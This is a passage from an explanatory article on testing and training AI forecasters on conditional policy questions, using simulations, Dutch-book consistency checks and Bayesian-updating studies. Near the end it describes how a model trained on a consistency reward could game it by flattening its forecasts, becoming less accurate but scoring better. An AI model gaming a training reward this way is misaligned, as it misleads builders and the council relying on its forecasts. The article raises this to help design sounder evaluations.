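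The models' ranking on ForecastBench-Sim had a rank correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on real-world questions in Metaculus's FutureEval, but only 0.37 with their ranking on those in ForecastBench. After Lee and colleagues controlled for general ability, the correlations were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The simulated test may therefore measure little beyond general ability.

### Simulation as a training ground

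Replays would solve several of the earlier training problems. In the GRPO example with a true probability of 30%, the correct forecast scored best only on average. With replays, the reward can be minus the excess score, which gives the four forecasts (20%, 30%, 40% and 70%) rewards of −0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.16. After GRPO subtracts the average reward, each forecast receives on every question the advantage that real outcomes would give it only on average. The builder can also reward both branches, so she doesn't have to mask the one that didn't happen or put large weights on rare decisions.

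Simulated questions also take little computing time to produce. A thousand Micropolis replays take less than two minutes on one processor core, and 27 cloud machines completed 8,000 FreeCiv replays in about three hours. Lee and colleagues propose using such worlds for reinforcement learning, and Ashok and colleagues also suggest training forecasters in simulators. Nobody has yet shown that a language model trained this way becomes better at forecasting real events. It might learn how FreeCiv's civilisations behave, which would not help with real decisions.

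Tetlock saw the same difficulty with people. He hoped to connect skill in simulated worlds with skill in the real one through related beliefs. Nobody can settle whether NATO's expansion into the Baltic states worsened relations with Russia. But people's views on it tend to correlate with their forecasts of what today's policies will lead to, and some of those forecasts can later be checked. If people who reason well about simulated history also make better conditional forecasts about real events, the skill probably transfers.

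A builder can test a model more directly by training it on FreeCiv and Micropolis, then using Starsim and unpublished randomised trials to compare its forecasts from before and after training. If it improves on Starsim but not on the trials, it has probably learned only to forecast simulators. As with any trial, she should score the predicted difference between the branches separately.

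## Consistency checks that need no outcome

Votes, trials and replays test a forecast against something that happened. A builder can also test a model's answers against each other as soon as the model gives them, even if the vote never takes place or the outcome is fifty years away. The probabilities of related events must be consistent, and if they aren't, at least one is wrong.

For conditional forecasts, the basic rule is the averaging law from the first section:

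P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X)

Suppose a model gives the bus city a 24% chance of cutting fares, a 57% chance of ridership growth with a cut and a 22% chance without one. The weighted average is 0.24 × 0.57 + 0.76 × 0.22 = 0.304, so the model's unconditional forecast of ridership growth should be about 30%. If that forecast is 45%, the model's forecasts are inconsistent.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

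A hypothetical trader can buy and sell contracts at the model's probabilities. She sells a contract on growth for 45 cents. She buys two conditional bets on growth. One costs 57 cents and is called off unless the council cuts fares. The other costs 22 cents and is called off if the council cuts fares. She also pays 8.4 cents for 0.35 of a contract that pays $1 if the council cuts fares.

| What happens | Contract sold at 45¢ | Bet given a cut | Bet given no cut | 0.35 of a "cut" contract | Total |
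|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, ridership grows | −55¢ | +43¢ | 0 | +26.6¢ | +14.6¢ |
| Cut, it doesn't | +45¢ | −57¢ | 0 | +26.6¢ | +14.6¢ |
| No cut, ridership grows | −55¢ | 0 | +78¢ | −8.4¢ | +14.6¢ |
| No cut, it doesn't | +45¢ | 0 | −22¢ | −8.4¢ | +14.6¢ |

She makes 14.6 cents whatever happens, which is the gap between 45 and 30.4. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities exactly when the set is coherent, meaning that one probability distribution fits all of them.

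At fixed prices, the trader could repeat her bets forever and make an unlimited profit, so the size of an inconsistency needs another measure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and six co-authors, treats each forecast as the opening price in a market where prices move as people trade. Someone who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and earns nothing on a conditional question whose condition fails. The violation is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to a consistent set. For the averaging rule, with a direct forecast d and an average a, it comes to

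−2 ln(√(d × a) + √((1 − d)(1 − a)))

The bus forecasts fail with a score of 0.023. Any set of answers that scores 0.01 or more fails, and giving an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01. This standard is loose, because with the other three answers unchanged, the model could give any unconditional forecast from 22% to 39% and pass.

### How models did, and whether consistency tracks accuracy

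Three of the paper's ten checks involve conditional forecasts. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed these and, for comparison, one ordinary check. It also shows how closely violations tracked Brier losses across about a dozen forecasters. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting sites and the second for questions written from news.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier loss |
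|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The identity above | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |
| Joint | P(X) × P(Y\|X) = P(X and Y) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chain | The joint rule for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Negation | P(Y) + P(not Y) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62, 0.49 |

The joint check was the best guide to accuracy, and the averaging check was one of the worst. Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because stronger models are generally better. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier losses, at 0.55 and 0.38.

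Paleka's team then tried to enforce consistency. They had GPT-4o mini forecast several related questions, then replaced its answer with the one that a trader's profitable bets would lead to. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rule the team enforced, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Newer models are still inconsistent, though some only slightly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They calculated that the profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by Brier loss (a rank correlation of 0.91), although the losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B was less consistent on questions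 that linked two shares.

The result depends a lot on whether the model sees the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, the guaranteed profit nearly disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same with questions about world events. When the questions were asked in separate chats, models broke the rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 in one case out of 30. A model that has just answered 24%, 57% and 22% can work out that the next answer should be 30%, so a builder should ask each question in a new chat to test the model's forecasts rather than its arithmetic.

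### Do models update as Bayes' theorem requires?

If the council votes for the cut and nothing else happens, the model's new forecast should equal the 57% it gave beforehand. Tests of how models respond to evidence are therefore consistency checks too. By Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the bus city, the odds of a fuel price spike are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A cut is eight times as likely with a spike as without one, so news of a cut should raise the odds to 2, a probability of 67%.

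Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*) compared models' updates with the updates implied by the models' own probabilities in 6,460 cases. Larger models came closer, with a correlation of 0.906 between a model's consistency and the logarithm of its size. But every model updated too little. Measured in log odds, the typical update was 30% to 48% of the implied size. At 48%, a forecaster who learned of the fare cut would put the chance of a fuel spike at 40% instead of 67%. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text, and the researchers could not explain why the updates were too small.

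Other tests found similar results. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on simulated tasks in which evidence arrives over several turns. Larger models did better but matched the Bayesian answer only occasionally. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) introduced EvolveCast, which collects a model's forecast on a Metaculus question before and after the model reads a news item. Across 1,613 before-and-after pairs, models tended to change their forecasts too little. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cautions that the main results compare errors and directions, and don't directly compare the size of models' updates with the size of people's.

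A model's forecast can also drift without new information. A forecaster who expects her forecast to rise should raise it now, so her current forecast should not predict the direction of her next update. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's updates during reasoning depended on its starting forecast. A score of zero is ideal, and a positive score means the updates tend to reinforce the model's initial opinion. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. The average on forecasting questions was 0.037, so a model that started 10 points higher gained about 0.4 points more at each step. Set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier losses. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no score differed significantly from zero.

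More recent results are better. Filbry and colleagues invented a world of protein types, gave models every probability they needed and compared their updates with the exact answer. Without reasoning, models assigned the true type a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 matched the ideal reasoner, and in a version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by writing and running its own simulation. The arithmetic of updating is therefore no longer an obstacle for the best models. A council's forecaster must also judge how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, because nobody supplies those numbers.

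### A causal answer can pass or fail

The council needs the interventional answers, 38% with the cut and 28% without it. They pass the averaging check too:

0.24 × 0.38 + 0.76 × 0.28 = 0.304

A builder can't tell from a pass alone whether the model estimated the effect of the cut or treated the cut as a sign of expensive fuel. The two averages agree because the cut adds 10 points whether or not fuel prices spike.

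Suppose instead that the cut adds 30 points during a spike and 5 points otherwise. The average effect is still 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points, so the right answers for the council are still 38% and 28%. But councils mostly cut fares during spikes, when cuts work best, so the unconditional chance of growth rises to 33.2%. Weighted by the chance of a cut, the correct causal answers average almost three points less than this, while the observational answers, 68% and 22%, match it.

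The joint check is more informative. In the original city, the model should give a 13.6% chance of a cut with ridership growth and a 24% chance of a cut, which imply a 57% chance of growth given a cut. If it then answers 38% to the council's question, it fails the joint check, as a model that treats the cut as an intervention should. A careless model could also fail, so the builder should repeat both questions with the fuel price stated in the prompt. The fuel price is the only common cause of the cut and ridership growth, so once the model knows it, the observational and interventional answers are the same. A coherent model will then pass, and a model that still fails is inconsistent.

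### Four checks for a policy forecaster

Builders can run four more checks on any conditional question. As with placebos, a difference counts only if it exceeds the variation between repeats of the same question.

| Check | In the bus example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the condition | "Cuts all fares by a fifth", then "lowers every fare by 20%" | The forecast depends on wording, so effects smaller than the difference are not trustworthy |
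| Swap the branches | Put "keep fares" first and "cut fares" second | The forecast depends on an option's position |
| Add an irrelevant condition | "Suppose the council meets on Tuesday as planned" | The model treats any supposition as news |
| Vary the size of the intervention | Cuts of 5%, 20% and 50% | The model responds to the phrase "fare cut" and not to the price |

A paraphrase must keep the meaning. "If fares fall" is not a paraphrase of "if the council votes to cut fares", because fares might fall for other reasons, so a good forecaster may answer the two differently. Andrews and Sarkar offer a partial remedy for forecasts that change when two options are swapped. They asked every question about two shares twice, exchanging the labels, and averaged the results. A builder can average forecasts over both orders, but should also report the difference between them.

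Irrelevant remarks can harm forecasts more than the placebo tests in simulated worlds suggested. Andrews and Sarkar added notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the notes significantly raised GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, some about tenfold. The worst were an expression of optimism and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Across five runs, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so chance variation was not the main cause of its inconsistency. A council's staff should therefore keep their hopes out of the prompt.

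Varying the size of the cut needs the most judgement. If the forecast is 38% for all three cuts, the model probably isn't using the size. If a larger cut gets a lower forecast, the model may have made a mistake, or it may expect crowded buses to drive passengers away. The builder has to read its reasoning to find out. Varying the outcome gives a stricter test, because a ridership rise of at least 10% can't be more likely than a rise of at least 5%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, even when they appeared well calibrated.

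### Consistency as a training reward

Ordinary training on outcomes improves consistency somewhat. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that OpenForecaster's training, which did not reward consistency, reduced violations on Paleka's checks by 15% overall. Violations fell by 75% on the check that two events can't be more likely to both happen than either one is to happen, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

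Several researchers propose rewarding consistency directly, which would provide feedback on branches that never happen. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests penalizing a model by the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book could make from its forecasts. Lee and colleagues, in their proposal for training forecasters on a massive scale, suggest an extra reward for coherent answers to related questions. Andrews also describes an experiment in which training on a self-consistency objective made a model's updates less predictable. Neither proposal includes a test on policy questions.

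A serious flaw of such a reward is that it doesn't identify which answer is wrong. The model that gave growth a 45% chance could become consistent by lowering that forecast to 30%, by raising the chance of a fare cut from 24% to 66%, or by answering 30% with the cut, without it and overall. The last set of answers satisfies the averaging rule for any chance of a cut and passes the paraphrase, swap and irrelevant-condition checks, but it would lead the council to believe that fares don't affect growth.

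Outcome scores may be too weak to prevent this. In the earlier example where the cut added 10 points, ignoring the cut raised a model's average Brier loss by only 0.0025, while the inconsistent bus forecasts carry a penalty of 0.023. If the builder adds the loss and the penalty, a model can lower its total by flattening its forecasts, even though they become less accurate. When the effect varies with fuel prices, the reward is also higher for 68% and 22% than for the correct 38% and 28%. A builder who wants causal forecasts should therefore apply the averaging rule only when the prompt states the common causes.

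Paleka's team suggest having an adversary choose the checks the model is most likely to fail, so that the model can't learn a few by rote. The builder should also keep some checks out of training, along with conditions known to matter, because passing a check is no further evidence once the model has learned to satisfy it.
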